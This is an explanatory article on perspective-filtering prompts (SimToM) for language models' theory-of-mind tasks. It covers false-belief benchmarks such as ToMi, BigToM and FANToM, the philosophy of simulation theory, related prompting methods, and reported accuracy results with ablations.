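# Perspective-filtering prompts and simulation in language models' theory-of-mind tasks

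## False-belief stories and two accounts of how minds are read

Perspective filtering is a two-stage method of prompting a language model when a question depends on what a character in a story believes. The model first cuts the story down to the events that the character witnessed, and then answers from the shortened text. The researchers who proposed the method in 2023 took the idea from simulation theory, a philosophical account of how people understand other minds. They wanted to correct a mistake that a very short story is enough to bring out:

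> Sally puts her ball in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the ball from the basket to a box. Sally comes back. Where will she look for her ball?

She will look in the basket, because she left the ball there and does not know that Anne moved it. Answering "in the box" is a reality error, which means giving the true state of the world when the question was about someone's belief. Four-year-old children generally pass this test and three-year-olds generally fail it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997, revised 2017). Language models fail it too. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which introduced perspective filtering under the name SimToM, reports that models answering in a single pass often described the world when the question was about a character's mind.

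### Question types and scoring

The Sally story tests theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people and to use those states to predict their behaviour. Philosophers often call this ability mindreading, partly because "theory of mind" sounds like an endorsement of one explanation of how it works.

"Where will Sally look?" is a first-order question because it is about one person's view of the world. A second-order question is about one person's view of another person's thoughts, such as where Anne expects Sally to look. Either can be a false-belief question, in which the character's belief no longer matches the facts of the story. In the matched control, a true-belief question, Sally stays in the room, watches Anne move the ball and correctly believes that it is in the box.

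A high score on false-belief questions means little without true-belief questions as a control. A program that always names the object's original location would get every false-belief version of the Sally story right without keeping track of Sally at all, and only the true-belief versions would expose it. A model that overlooked Anne's action would score just as well on the false-belief versions. True-belief questions have the opposite weakness, because a respondent who ignores Sally and reports where the ball is will get them all right.

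### ToMi, BigToM and FANToM

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* (Le, Boureau and Nickel, 2019) showed, for an earlier benchmark, that even a balanced set of stories can allow shortcuts. The benchmark's stories followed a few rigid templates, and a handful of rules about word order scored 100% without using any information about who the characters were. For a question about where someone would look, the rule checked whether anybody had left the room after the object was in place. If so, the answer was the object's location before the last exit; otherwise it was the final location.

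Le and colleagues built ToMi as the replacement. Its stories still come from templates, in flat sentences of four or five words. In one, Mila, Isla and Ava enter a closet, an orange is in a blue container, Isla leaves for the garage, and Ava moves the orange to a green bathtub. But a single randomised generator now produces the true-belief, false-belief and second-order false-belief stories, shuffles the order of exits and moves, and adds irrelevant people and remarks. Each story has six questions, which ask where the object is, where it was at the beginning, and two first-order and two second-order questions about belief. A story counts as correct only if the model answers all six correctly. The word-order rules still answered 77.5% of the individual questions on ToMi correctly, but got all six right for only 36.5% of the stories.

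Le and colleagues also trained three neural networks on these stories, all older designs than today's language models. On first-order questions without a false belief, the networks were right 85% to 96% of the time. On those with a false belief, two of them fell to 13% and 10%, and the third fell to 55%. The two lowest scores suggest that those networks had learned to report where the object was, regardless of whom the question was about.

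Later studies use a modified version of ToMi, in which other researchers corrected mislabelled second-order questions and added sentences saying where each container is. The original also had no answer options, and Wilf and colleagues found that language models then gave replies too vague to score, such as "the front yard" when both containers were in the front yard. They therefore listed the two containers as choices, which puts chance at 50%. A model can still score below that by declining to answer, as the Llama models in their study often did. Later studies have also largely dropped the all-six rule. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) did so in *Perceptions to Beliefs* because many stories in the corrected version no longer come with all six questions. Such studies report ToMi scores as averages over separate questions, the more lenient measure that Le and colleagues had wanted to avoid.

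BigToM has more natural stories. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) describes a causal template with slots for a character's situation, desire, first perception and belief, and then for an event that changes the facts. GPT-4 filled each slot with one sentence. In the running example, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. A further sentence sets the condition by stating whether Noor sees the swap. Gandhi and colleagues combined sentences from 200 filled templates in 25 ways to produce 5,000 items, each with two answer options and a chance level of 50%.

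There are three types of question. A forward-belief question asks what Noor thinks is in the pitcher, given what she saw. A forward-action question asks what she will do, which requires the model to infer her belief first. In a backward-belief question, the model is told what she did and must infer what she believed. People found backward-belief questions hard, answering 82% correctly in the true-belief condition and 72% in the false-belief condition.

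Gandhi and colleagues credit a model with a false-belief answer only if it also answers the true-belief version of the same story correctly. Random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time. Reporting only false-belief accuracy would have been badly misleading in one backward-belief condition, where GPT-4, with one worked example in its prompt, was right on 92% of the false-belief items but only 57% of the true-belief items, and on both for 49% of the stories.

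BigToM has its own weakness as a test of GPT-4, because GPT-4 wrote the stories. Gandhi and colleagues generated a second set with Claude 2 and found that GPT-4 scored about as well on it. Wilf and colleagues still treat GPT-4's high BigToM scores with caution.

Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) used conversations instead of narrated stories in *FANToM*, objecting that a narrator tends to give the answer away, for instance by mentioning that a character did not see something. BigToM stories contain such sentences. In ToMi the model has to work out from entries and exits who was in the room, and in FANToM it has to follow a conversation that people leave and rejoin. In one example, Kailey goes to get a coffee, Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever, and Kailey comes back. The model is then asked what breed Kailey would think the dog is. The dataset has about 10,000 questions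 and 256 conversations, which an earlier OpenAI model generated. Even the short version of a conversation averages nearly 14 turns of about 22 words each.

Each piece of information that someone missed leads to six types of question. One asks about a belief and lets the model answer freely. Another asks the same thing but offers two options, one based on everything said and one based only on what Kailey heard. The model must also list everyone who can answer the factual question ("What breed is Linda's dog?") and, after being told the answer, list everyone who knows it. Each list question also has a yes-or-no version that asks about one person at a time. Chance is 50% for the two-option question but much lower for a list, which gets no partial credit. With four people in the conversation, guessing yes or no at random for each name gives the right list one time in sixteen. The strictest scores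 require correct answers to every type of question about the same fact. All six types depend on who knows what, so Kim and colleagues regard a model that gets some right and others wrong as showing only an illusory theory of mind.

They designed the dataset around a criterion from the psychologists François Quesque and Yves Rossetti, who require a test of theory of mind to distinguish the respondent's own view from the character's. If both think that the remote control is on the sofa, the answer "on the sofa" could reflect either view. Kailey's case meets the criterion because the model is given the whole conversation, including the dog's breed, which Kailey does not know. Unlike Sally, who is mistaken about the ball, Kailey has no idea what breed the dog is, so the right answer is that she does not know. Jung and colleagues still group such items with false beliefs. Their true-belief items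 in FANToM are conversations in which the others tell the returning person what they discussed.

The wording of the prompt matters as much as the choice of stories. In zero-shot prompting, the model receives the text, the question and any answer options, but no worked example. Chain-of-thought prompting adds an instruction to write out the reasoning step by step before answering. Researchers can also supply an example with the reasoning spelled out, but Gandhi and colleagues warn that a model can solve most BigToM items by copying the pattern of that example. Wilf and colleagues therefore compared perspective filtering with zero-shot prompts, with and without chain of thought.

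### Simulation theory

Philosophers and psychologists have argued since the 1980s about how people answer questions like the one about Sally. According to simulation theory, we attribute mental states by running our own reasoning on the other person's situation, whereas according to theory-theory we apply general knowledge about how minds work. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared the two accounts to two ways of predicting how an aircraft will behave in bad weather. An engineer can calculate the answer from aerodynamic theory, or build a model of the aircraft and run a simulation. Simulation theorists add that we don't have to build a model to predict other people, because we can use our own minds as the model.

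The modern form of simulation theory dates from 1986, when Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each published a paper defending it. In Gordon's version, one imagines being Sally rather than imagining oneself in her position. The word "I" then refers to Sally, much as it refers to the character when an actor speaks a part. To find out what she believes, one considers the world as it is for her, rather than her mind. Gordon took this step from Gareth Evans, who had noticed that people answer questions about their own beliefs by considering the world. Asked whether I believe that Manchester is bigger than Sheffield, I simply consider whether it is. Gordon calls this the ascent routine and extends it to other people: "Reporting O's beliefs is just reporting what is there," where O is the person simulated and "there" is the world as O takes it to be.

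Applied to the opening story, the routine is short. I imagine that I put the ball in the basket, went out and came back. I ask myself where the ball is. It is in the basket, and I give that as Sally's answer. In most cases, Gordon thinks, such an exercise needs neither introspection nor the concept of belief. (Gordon also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, together with Luca Barlassina. It reports the objections to his view fairly fully, but one of the parties to the dispute helped to write it.)

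Alvin Goldman's account is more elaborate than Gordon's. A person feeds pretend beliefs and desires into the decision-making system that guides their own actions, but runs it "off-line", so that no action follows. For Sally, the pretend inputs are a wish to have the ball and a belief that it is in the basket, and the output is a pretend decision to look in the basket. The person then recognises by introspection what kind of state this output is, and judges that Sally is in a state of that kind. Goldman counts only this judgement as reading Sally's mind, whereas for Gordon the act of imagination can itself be a way of representing her state.

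Whoever answers the question also knows that the ball is in the box, and must keep this knowledge out of the simulation, a step called quarantine. Simulation theorists expect quarantine to take effort, because by default we attribute our own beliefs to others and adjust only when we notice a relevant difference between their situation and ours. They therefore predict egocentric errors, in which people credit others with their own knowledge or preferences. Such errors are common. Psychologists have documented a "curse of knowledge", the tendency to assume that others know what we know, and Goldman counts it as evidence for simulation theory.

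The other central idea is process reuse, which means using the same reasoning for another person's situation as for one's own. Susan Hurley argued that reuse, not likeness, makes something a simulation. Suppose that Lisa is looking at a banana, and a woman with encyclopaedic knowledge of vision calculates what Lisa's experience must be like. Her mental image may match Lisa's experience very closely, but she got it from a theory. Someone who pictures a banana in the ordinary way is simulating, because he reuses his own visual system. Goldman replied that reuse is not enough, since a person who pictures the Golden Gate Bridge also reuses the visual system but is not thereby simulating Lisa. The encyclopaedia entry's definition requires both conditions, so one mental state simulates another if the first resembles the second and comes from reusing the kind of mechanism that normally produces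 the second.

Heal did not want the definition of simulation to mention mechanisms. If people used two separate systems with the same logic, one for real decisions and one for imagined ones, she would still count the imagined decisions as simulations. Her version of the theory, which she calls co-cognition, is about thinking through the same subject matter as the other person. If you want sushi and believe you can order it by phoning a certain restaurant, I can work out what you will do by thinking about sushi and telephones, with no knowledge of psychology. Heal limits the claim to rational steps from one thought to another. It doesn't cover predicting your state of mind after you have taken a drug, because I need to know what the drug does and can't learn that by thinking along with you. The step from "I left the ball in the basket" to "I should look in the basket" is clearly rational,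 so the claim covers it.

### Theory-theory

Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman, two developmental psychologists, defended a version of theory-theory that compares the child to a scientist. The child collects evidence about how people behave, forms hypotheses about what goes on in their minds, and revises those hypotheses when they fail. Other theory-theorists hold that much of this knowledge is innate. In both versions the knowledge is mostly tacit, meaning that people use it without being able to state it.

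One such rule links perception to the mind. According to the encyclopaedia, if a person is in front of an object, looks at it, has working eyesight and is in good viewing conditions, then other things being equal she will see it. Developmental psychologists summarise what follows from this as "seeing leads to knowing", a slogan that Jung and colleagues adopt for their tests of language models. Another rule links the mind to action. If a person wants something and believes that a certain act will get it, then other things being equal she will decide to perform that act.

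For theory-theorists, answering the Sally question takes a short deduction from rules of this kind. Sally saw the ball in the basket, so she came to believe it was there. She was out of the room and did not see Anne move it, so her belief has not changed. She wants the ball, and people look for things where they believe them to be, so she will look in the basket. The person answering does not have to imagine being Sally or take up her view of the room.

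Simulation theorists consider this uneconomical, because people can consult their own decision-making system instead of storing rules about how others decide. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) makes a similar argument about machines. It calls storing a very large number of theories about other people wasteful, and proposes that a machine with no evidence about another agent should begin by applying its own reasoning to that agent. Many philosophers and psychologists now think that people use both methods, though they disagree about how much people use each. Some have doubted that simulation is distinct from using a theory.

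Both theories predict the answer "in the basket", so a correct answer does not show which process produced it. They differ more in how they explain a wrong answer. For Gopnik and Wellman, a three-year-old who says "in the box" has an immature theory that cannot yet properly account for false beliefs. A simulation theorist can say instead that the child failed to quarantine his or her own knowledge. Goldman and his co-author Lucy Jordan use a similar idea to explain why infants seem to track false beliefs years before children pass the spoken test. In an experiment by Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon, 15-month-olds looked longer when an actor who had not seen a toy being moved reached for its real location, as if they had expected her to act on her outdated belief. Goldman and Jordan suggest that infants can already imagine the world as it seems to the actor, without judging that she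 believes anything. They think that to pass the spoken test, a child must also make that judgement and suppress what he or she knows about the toy, and that both abilities take about three more years to develop.

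## How perspective filtering works, step by step

Wilf and colleagues run the two stages of SimToM as separate calls to the same model. The first call contains the full story and a character's name but not the question, so the model cannot cut the story to suit an answer. The second call contains only the question and the parts of the story that the model kept, so the events it cut cannot distract it.

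The researchers' code, not the model, selects the character whose view to take. It finds the character's name by position, which is always the third word of the question in ToMi ("Where will Sally look for the ball?") and the first word of the story in BigToM.

### The two prompts

In the body of their paper, Wilf and colleagues shorten the first prompt to one question about which events the character knows about. The prompts they ran, printed in an appendix, are longer and differ between the two datasets.

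For ToMi, the first prompt contains three rules. Characters know about everything they do themselves. Characters in a room also know about everything else that happens there, including who comes and goes, where the objects are and whether anyone moves them. Characters who have left a room stop learning about events in it, though they can come back. The model must then list the events that the named character knows about, without explaining its choices. Because the prompt supplies the rules for what people know, the model only has to keep track of who is in which room and apply them.

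The model has even less to work out in BigToM, because the stories state whether the character noticed the event that changed the facts. The prompt for the GPT models begins with "Imagine you are" and the character's name, and mentions that the story has an unexpected event. If the last sentence states that the character notices, sees or realises what happened, the model should return the story unchanged. Otherwise it should return only the sentences before the event. In one story, a woodcarver named Olumide has picked out a sharp chisel, and a child drops and blunts it while Olumide is talking to someone else. The last sentence states that he does not notice, so the model should return only the sentences before the child drops the chisel.

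Cutting a story short in this way is cruder than filtering it, and it would fail if the character did something important after the event she missed. Wilf and colleagues illustrate SimToM with such a story. A woman fills a cup with whole milk, a man swaps it for oat milk behind her back, and she then adds cinnamon. She should believe that the customer got whole milk with cinnamon, but a model that cut the story at the swap would also leave out the cinnamon. The BigToM prompt relies on the unexpected event coming near the end. Jung and colleagues criticise SimToM for this tailoring, noting that its prompts contain hints specific to ToMi and depend on a fixed pattern in BigToM.

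The second call is much the same for both datasets. It contains the filtered story, the line "You are" followed by the character's name, the question with its two options, and a request for a short answer. The question stays in the third person, so a model that has just read "You are Sally" must say where Sally will look. To keep the Llama 2 models from declining to answer, Wilf and colleagues added a line to the ToMi prompt telling these models not to say they lacked information.

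The first prompt also has a version with worked examples. In one, William enters a dining room where Lily already is, sees that some underpants are in a box, leaves, comes back, and watches Lily move the underpants to a suitcase. The sample answer keeps seven of the eleven sentences. It omits Lily's arrival, which came before William's, and somebody else's visit to the cellar. It also omits "William dislikes the eggplant", although William presumably knows this about himself. That omission is harmless because the question is never about the eggplant, but it shows that a filtered story records only what a character witnessed, not everything the character knows.

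### A story worked by hand

The following story is in the style of ToMi, including the extra sentences that say where each container is:

1. Nina enters the kitchen.
2. Omar enters the kitchen.
3. The key is in the drawer.
4. The drawer is in the kitchen.
5. Nina leaves the kitchen.
6. Omar moves the key to the jar.
7. The jar is in the kitchen.
8. Nina enters the garden.

The question is where Nina will look for the key. She was in the kitchen for events 1 to 5 and performed event 8 herself, so the filter keeps those and removes events 6 and 7, which happened without her. The six remaining sentences mention only one container, so in the second call the model only has to look up where the key is. The jar now appears only among the answer options. A reality error is still possible, but nothing in the filtered text suggests that answer.

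In the true-belief version, Nina leaves after event 7 instead of event 4, so she witnesses everything and the correct filter returns all eight sentences. The second call is then an ordinary zero-shot prompt with the line "You are Nina" added, and the right answer is the jar. Filtering can't help here, but it can still introduce an error. If the model mistakenly deletes Omar's move because Nina leaves at some point, the remaining text places the key in the drawer, and the model answers "in the drawer". That answer follows from the filtered text, and the model can't correct it because the second call doesn't include the full story. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *PICTURE*, give an example of a filter that wrongly removes the second event of a story. They suspect that strict output formats partly cause such errors, since a model may reason less well when it also has to produce an exact subset of sentences.

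Deleting too much does more harm than deleting too little. If the filter leaves event 6 in the false-belief version, the model is in roughly the same position as it would be without a filter, and may still answer correctly. If the filter deletes event 6 from the true-belief version, the model has almost no chance of answering correctly.

The second-order question "Where does Omar think Nina will look for the key?" is harder. Omar witnessed events 2 to 7. He arrived after event 1 and does not know that Nina went into the garden. His filtered story includes his own move, so the model may again wrongly answer "in the jar". SimToM does no further filtering, because the third word of the question is Omar's name and its code filters only for him. In the second call, the model must work out that Nina missed the move, even though the move is still in the filtered story.

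Answering by deletion alone requires filtering Omar's six events again, this time for Nina. She was there for events 2 to 5 and absent for 6 and 7, so the remaining events leave the key in the drawer. But the first filter removed event 1, the only sentence that says Nina entered the kitchen, so the second filter depends on inferring her presence from her departure in event 5. People make this inference without noticing, but a program that searched for her entrance would find none.

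A shortcut avoids the problem by using W(s), the set of characters who witness event s. Nina's filtered story contains the events for which W(s) includes Nina, in their original order. For Omar's view of Nina's beliefs, the shortcut keeps the events for which W(s) includes both of them. Nina witnessed events 1 to 5 and 8, and Omar witnessed events 2 to 7, so the shortcut keeps events 2 to 5, the same four as before.

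The two procedures agree as long as witnesses always know about each other, as they do in ToMi, where everyone in a room sees everyone else. They can disagree when someone watches in secret. Suppose Nina sees event 6 through the kitchen window and Omar doesn't notice her. Both have witnessed the move, so the shortcut keeps it and gives the answer "in the jar". But Omar doesn't know that Nina saw him, so he still expects her to look in the drawer. Filtering twice gives the right answer because the sentence about the window is missing from Omar's story.

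### Dividing the work between models and programs

In SimToM, the language model works out which events a character witnessed, removes the others, and answers the question. Other methods give some of this work to programs or to separately trained models.

Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, took the first two jobs away from the model that answers. Their method, SymbolicToM, appeared in June 2023, five months before SimToM. It reads a story one sentence at a time and maintains a graph of the true state of the world, in which people, objects, containers and rooms are nodes, and links record relations such as "is in". Each sentence triggers four steps:

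1. A model trained to detect contradictions marks the links that the sentence makes out of date.
2. A language model states the result of the action, for example "The key is in the jar", and another tool turns this statement into a new link.
3. The program counts as witnesses all the characters whose nodes connect to the new link, directly or through other nodes.
4. The program deletes the outdated links.

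The order matters. In event 6 of the kitchen story, Omar moves the key while the jar's location is still unknown. The new link between key and jar therefore connects to the kitchen, and so to Omar, only through the old link between key and drawer. If the program deleted the old link first, it would find no witnesses.

After each sentence, the program copies the change into a separate graph for each witness. It also keeps a graph for each chain of characters, such as Omar's view of Nina's beliefs, and updates this graph only if everyone in the chain is a witness. This is the shortcut described above, so it would fail if a character watched in secret. With n characters and questions up to order m, there are n to the power m graphs, counting Nina's view of her own beliefs as her beliefs. Three characters need nine graphs for second-order questions and 27 for third-order ones.

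To find out where Omar thinks Nina will look, the program retrieves the graph for Omar and Nina, collects the story sentences attached to its links, and passes them to the language model with the question "Where is the key?" The model can answer this question without reasoning about anyone's beliefs. SymbolicToM thus simplifies the last step as well as the first two, whereas SimToM keeps the original question.

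SymbolicToM raised GPT-3 Davinci's accuracy on ToMi by 38 percentage points to 92%, averaged over question types. Sclar and colleagues also built longer stories by joining two false-belief episodes, and SymbolicToM raised GPT-4's score on these from 58% to 100%. A smaller GPT-3 model that they had trained on ToMi scored 98.5% on ToMi but only 51% on the longer stories.

The program depends on simple wording, however. Its gains shrank when Sclar and colleagues paraphrased the sentences, because the contradiction detector and the tool that extracts links made more mistakes. The program also assumes that stories are in chronological order and that people witness everything in their location, but as Sclar and colleagues point out, someone in the USA does not witness everything that happens there. Jung and colleagues checked a sample of the program's witness lists and found that it listed everyone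 in the room as a witness to a character's private opinion about a skirt.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) re-creates SymbolicToM with two prompts and has the language model keep the records itself. With the first prompt, the model lists who believes what, when and on what evidence, including beliefs about other people's beliefs. With the second, it answers from that list.

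In PercepToM, which Jung and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model judges who witnessed what, and a program deletes the sentences a character didn't witness. The model first writes out each sentence of the story with a list of the people who perceived it, a task they call perception inference. The program then uses string matching to keep only the sentences whose lists contain the character's name. For event 6, the model should list only Omar, so the program would drop that sentence from Nina's version of the story.

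PercepToM's final prompt contains the remaining sentences, introduced as past scenes that the character knows about, followed by the question. Unlike SimToM's prompt, it does not instruct the model to be the character. The same procedure applies to conversations, with utterances instead of sentences and an audience instead of witnesses. With PercepToM, GPT-4 Turbo correctly answered every false-belief question in a sample from ToMi.

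*TimeToM* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, July 2024) focuses mainly on second-order questions. The language model first numbers the sentences as points in time, then writes a chain of beliefs for each character from the events that the character knows about. For a first-order question, it reduces the chain to facts about objects and answers from those. For a second-order question, it first answers from the whole chain, including other people's entrances and exits. A tool called the belief solver then finds the times when both characters were present and rewrites the question as a first-order question about that period. In the kitchen story, the new question would be where Nina looks for the key, given events 2 to 5. The model uses this reasoning as feedback to reconsider its first answer.

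On second-order ToMi questions, the feedback raised GPT-4's accuracy from 79% to 95% and GPT-3.5's from 65% to 72%. Hou and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to errors in GPT-3.5's belief chains, which do more damage when the solver compares two chains. Across all ToMi questions, GPT-4 scored 96% with TimeToM and 87.8% with SimToM. TimeToM needs at least four calls to the model per question, while SimToM needs two.

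*Decompose-ToM* (Sarangi, Elgarf and Salam, January 2025) also cites simulation theory as its inspiration, and has the language model simulate one character's perspective inside another's. It divides the work into four smaller tasks: identifying the character in question, rewording the question, updating the state of the world, and checking whether a character has access to a piece of information. Applied to the kitchen story, such a procedure would first take Omar's view and ask where Nina will look, then take Nina's view within Omar's and ask where the key is. The model still makes all the judgements, while the algorithm does the planning. The paper reports significant improvements over baseline methods on higher-order questions and on a conversational task.

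*EnigmaToM*, published in March 2025, introduced a neural knowledge base to track the states of people and objects in a story. Jeon and Lee describe it as the only method in this group that trains such a component. A separate neural network therefore does the tracking, rather than the language model or a hand-written program. Like TimeToM, EnigmaToM also turns higher-order questions into first-order ones.

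The *EnigmaToM* study also raises doubts about TimeToM's results. In its rerun of TimeToM on ToMi with seven newer models, TimeToM beat plain prompting with only one, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, which scored 86.5% with TimeToM and 71.7% without it. GPT-4o's score fell from 76.7% to 72.3% with TimeToM. SimToM, too, helped only the large Qwen model. The gains that Hou and colleagues measured with older models evidently do not carry over to every newer one.

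### Beliefs that deletion cannot represent

Deletion represents a character's beliefs as a selection of sentences from the story. The narrators of ToMi and BigToM are reliable, so each sentence was true when its event happened. A character whose beliefs come only from these sentences can be ignorant or out of date, but cannot be mistaken in any other way. Nina's belief about the key, for example, was correct until event 6. Deletion therefore cannot represent the many false beliefs that were never correct.

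Some beliefs come from what other people say. Suppose Omar phones Nina, who is in the garden, and falsely tells her that he has put the key in the toolbox. Nina hears him, so the filter should keep the sentence. The filtered story then contains Omar's claim but no narration that places the key in the toolbox, and the model must decide in the second call whether Nina believes him. She will look in the toolbox if she trusts him, but she may not if she knows that he enjoys practical jokes. The filter keeps the same sentences about the phone call in both cases, so filtering alone cannot determine what she believes.

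Filtering helps a little here because it hides the key's real location. TimeToM goes further and can treat a conversation as a moment when the speakers share their beliefs. This fits an honest report that the listener accepts, but not a lie, because the liar does not hold the belief he is trying to create.

People also form beliefs by inference. If Nina comes back and finds the drawer open and empty, she will stop believing that the key is in it, although she never saw Omar move it. *MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark around such cases. It reuses Noor, the barista from BigToM who believes that she is using oat milk. In one version she tastes the foam and finds it light and almond-like, which gives her good reason to change her mind. In another she sees a carton of almond milk nearby, which isn't a good enough reason. She perceives the clue in both versions, so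 a perfect filter would keep it in both, but deleting what she didn't perceive does not determine whether the clue justifies a new belief.

That question is difficult for language models. Chan and colleagues tested 18 of them, without any filtering, on 2,415 items. With a single clue and no request for step-by-step reasoning, the best model was right 86% of the time about whether the character should change her mind. The best score on what she should then believe was 75%. Three graduate students averaged about 94% on both tasks, though that is a small sample for a human standard. The models often treated a noticeable clue as sufficient evidence. The benchmark's labels also simplify belief change, since Noor might become less sure of the oat milk without giving up the belief, which they count as no change. Filtering can't express degrees of confidence either, because it only selects sentences.

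The third source is expectation. If Nina knows that Omar empties the drawer into the jar every evening, she may look in the jar first, even if she hasn't seen or heard him do it. Filtering methods tend to treat an object as staying where it was unless the filtered story mentions a change, and SymbolicToM builds this assumption into its graphs.

Human readers do not always follow it. Sclar and colleagues gave 20 people a ToMi story in which Ethan leaves the front yard for the kitchen, and Oliver then moves an object from a basket to another container. The official answer is that Ethan thinks the object is in the basket. When Oliver moved a hat to a box, 80% of readers gave this answer, but only 20% did when he moved an apple to a pantry. The story did not say where the pantry was, but pantries are usually in or near kitchens, so readers probably assumed that Ethan could see where the apple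 went.

Wilf and colleagues acknowledge that taking someone's perspective can require adding information as well as hiding it. They tried SimToM on 30 hand-picked questions from CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension dataset with more realistic texts. One question was about a blog post whose author wondered why a romantic interest had not answered a message. The post had no omniscient narrator and little to delete. When asked for the other person's perspective, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote in the first person that "I" might not yet have been fully committed to the relationship, or might have had other priorities such as schoolwork. The post mentioned studying only in passing, but the correct answer depended on schoolwork.

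In other cases the model's additions led to wrong answers, and once it wrote a detailed perspective around a premise it had made up. Wilf and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the trial, and 30 hand-picked questions would not support one. The trial does show that deletions are easier to check than additions. Anyone can compare a filtered ToMi story line by line with the original, but that comparison can't distinguish good inferences from inventions in a perspective the model wrote, because neither appears in the original.

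## The accuracy gains and the control experiments

Wilf and colleagues tested SimToM on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. These models are now old, so their scores show only how filtering affected the models of 2023. *UniToMBench* (2025), a later benchmark that also uses perspective-taking prompts, reports accuracies usually above 80% for GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini on questions about beliefs and emotions.

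The BigToM test had 800 questions, half about false beliefs and half about true ones. Wilf and colleagues left out the backward-belief questions. For ToMi, they drew 100 questions from each of ten types, which gave 400 false-belief questions, 400 true-belief questions and 200 factual questions about the object's location. One percentage point in the table below therefore represents four questions.

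| Model | Prompt | BigToM, false belief | BigToM, true belief | ToMi, false belief | ToMi, true belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Zero-shot | 47.5 | 59.75 | 28.25 | 50.75 |
| | Chain of thought | 31.5 | 65.75 | 24.0 | 58.75 |
| | SimToM | 70.5 | 44.0 | 40.0 | 46.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | Zero-shot | 41.25 | 61.5 | 39.25 | 50.25 |
| | Chain of thought | 52.25 | 59.75 | 16.5 | 63.5 |
| | SimToM | 61.75 | 54.25 | 35.5 | 72.0 |
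| GPT-3.5 | Zero-shot | 41.0 | 91.75 | 67.25 | 54.25 |
| | Chain of thought | 56.25 | 95.5 | 34.0 | 77.5 |
| | SimToM | 70.5 | 92.75 | 81.0 | 51.0 |
| GPT-4 | Zero-shot | 89.0 | 96.0 | 25.5 | 90.75 |
| | Chain of thought | 93.25 | 97.75 | 74.25 | 61.75 |
| | SimToM | 92.0 | 98.0 | 87.75 | 81.75 |

The largest gain is GPT-4's on ToMi, where its false-belief accuracy rose from 25.5% with a zero-shot prompt to 87.75% with SimToM. The zero-shot score is low because GPT-4 nearly always named the object's real location. On first-order questions, it got 2% of the false-belief items and 99.5% of the true-belief items right. Chain-of-thought prompting raised its overall false-belief accuracy to 74.25%, 13.5 points below SimToM.

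On BigToM, GPT-4 scored 92.0% with SimToM and 93.25% with chain of thought, a difference of five questions out of 400. GPT-4 had little room to improve. SimToM did better on questions about actions (90.0% against 87.5%) and worse on questions about beliefs (94.0% against 99.0%).

Most of GPT-3.5's improvement on BigToM came from questions about actions. Without filtering, it answered 69.5% of false-belief questions about beliefs correctly, but only 12.5% of those about actions. It often identified what Noor believed was in the pitcher, but usually predicted that she would act as if she knew about the swap. SimToM raised the action score to 63.0% and the belief score to 78.0%.

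Some of the larger gains look smaller against a better baseline. Chain of thought lowered false-belief accuracy on ToMi for every model except GPT-4, and it halved GPT-3.5's score. SimToM's lead of 47 points over chain of thought for GPT-3.5 is therefore a lead of under 14 points over the plain zero-shot prompt. Measured against whichever baseline was stronger, the false-belief gains on ToMi were between 11 and 14 points for three models, and the 13-billion-parameter Llama lost almost 4. On BigToM the two Llamas and GPT-3.5 gained between 9 and 23 points. (The text of the paper gives smaller BigToM gains over chain of thought, 8.6 points for the smaller Llama and 5.7 for GPT-3.5, and describes them as false-belief gains. Those figures come from the column for all questions. The false-belief gains were 39.0 and 14.25.)

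### Taking the method apart

SimToM differs from a zero-shot prompt in several ways, any of which might have raised the scores. Wilf and colleagues therefore tested variants that change part of the procedure, mainly on GPT-3.5.

One variant puts both steps into a single prompt. The model lists the events the character knows about, then answers from that list. This tests whether writing the list is enough to match SimToM's accuracy. On false-belief questions, the variant scored much lower than SimToM, with 58.75% against 81.0% on ToMi and 50.75% against 70.5% on BigToM. Wilf and colleagues conclude that perspective-taking needs a prompt of its own.

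That may be right, but the single prompt changes more than the number of calls. The model has the whole story in context while it answers and the question in context while it filters, and the instructions are longer. The comparison can't show which of these changes lowered accuracy. Wilf and colleagues observe that models given prompts of this kind fail by describing the world instead of the character's view of it, but the BigToM scores don't fit that explanation well. A model that described the world would do well on true-belief questions, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on those fell too, from 92.75% with SimToM to 58.75% with the single prompt. It seems to have had trouble with the whole task. The BigToM version of this prompt inserts the story twice and asks for a form with several fields, which may have made it hard for the model to follow.

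Another variant tests whether SimToM benefits simply from a second call by keeping both calls and dropping the filter. The model reasons step by step in the first call and answers from that reasoning in the second. False-belief accuracy was only 31.75% on ToMi and 37.25% on BigToM, so a second call doesn't help by itself.

The size of the drop is harder to interpret. Across all ToMi questions, the two-call variant scored 46.8%, while ordinary chain of thought in one call scored 64.1%. A neutral control would have left the score roughly unchanged, but this one lowered it, perhaps because the second call lost something the answer depended on. The 49-point gap between the two-call variant and SimToM on false beliefs therefore overstates what filtering contributed.

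Two other methods that use extra computation without a filter give cleaner evidence. Self-consistency, which samples several chains of thought and takes the most common answer, scored 33.5% on ToMi's false-belief questions, about the same as a single chain. Tree-of-Thoughts, in which the model proposes several lines of reasoning and votes on them, scored 25.75%. Wilf and colleagues suspect that its voting prompt suited the task badly because it was written for judging creative writing. Neither result suggests that GPT-3.5 only needed more attempts.

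The remaining variants improve the filter. In one, the first prompt includes worked examples of filtering (three for ToMi). The better filtering evidently improved GPT-3.5's answers. Its false-belief accuracy rose to 85.5% on ToMi and 90.5% on BigToM, while its true-belief accuracy rose from 51.0% to 62.75% on ToMi and stayed the same on BigToM.

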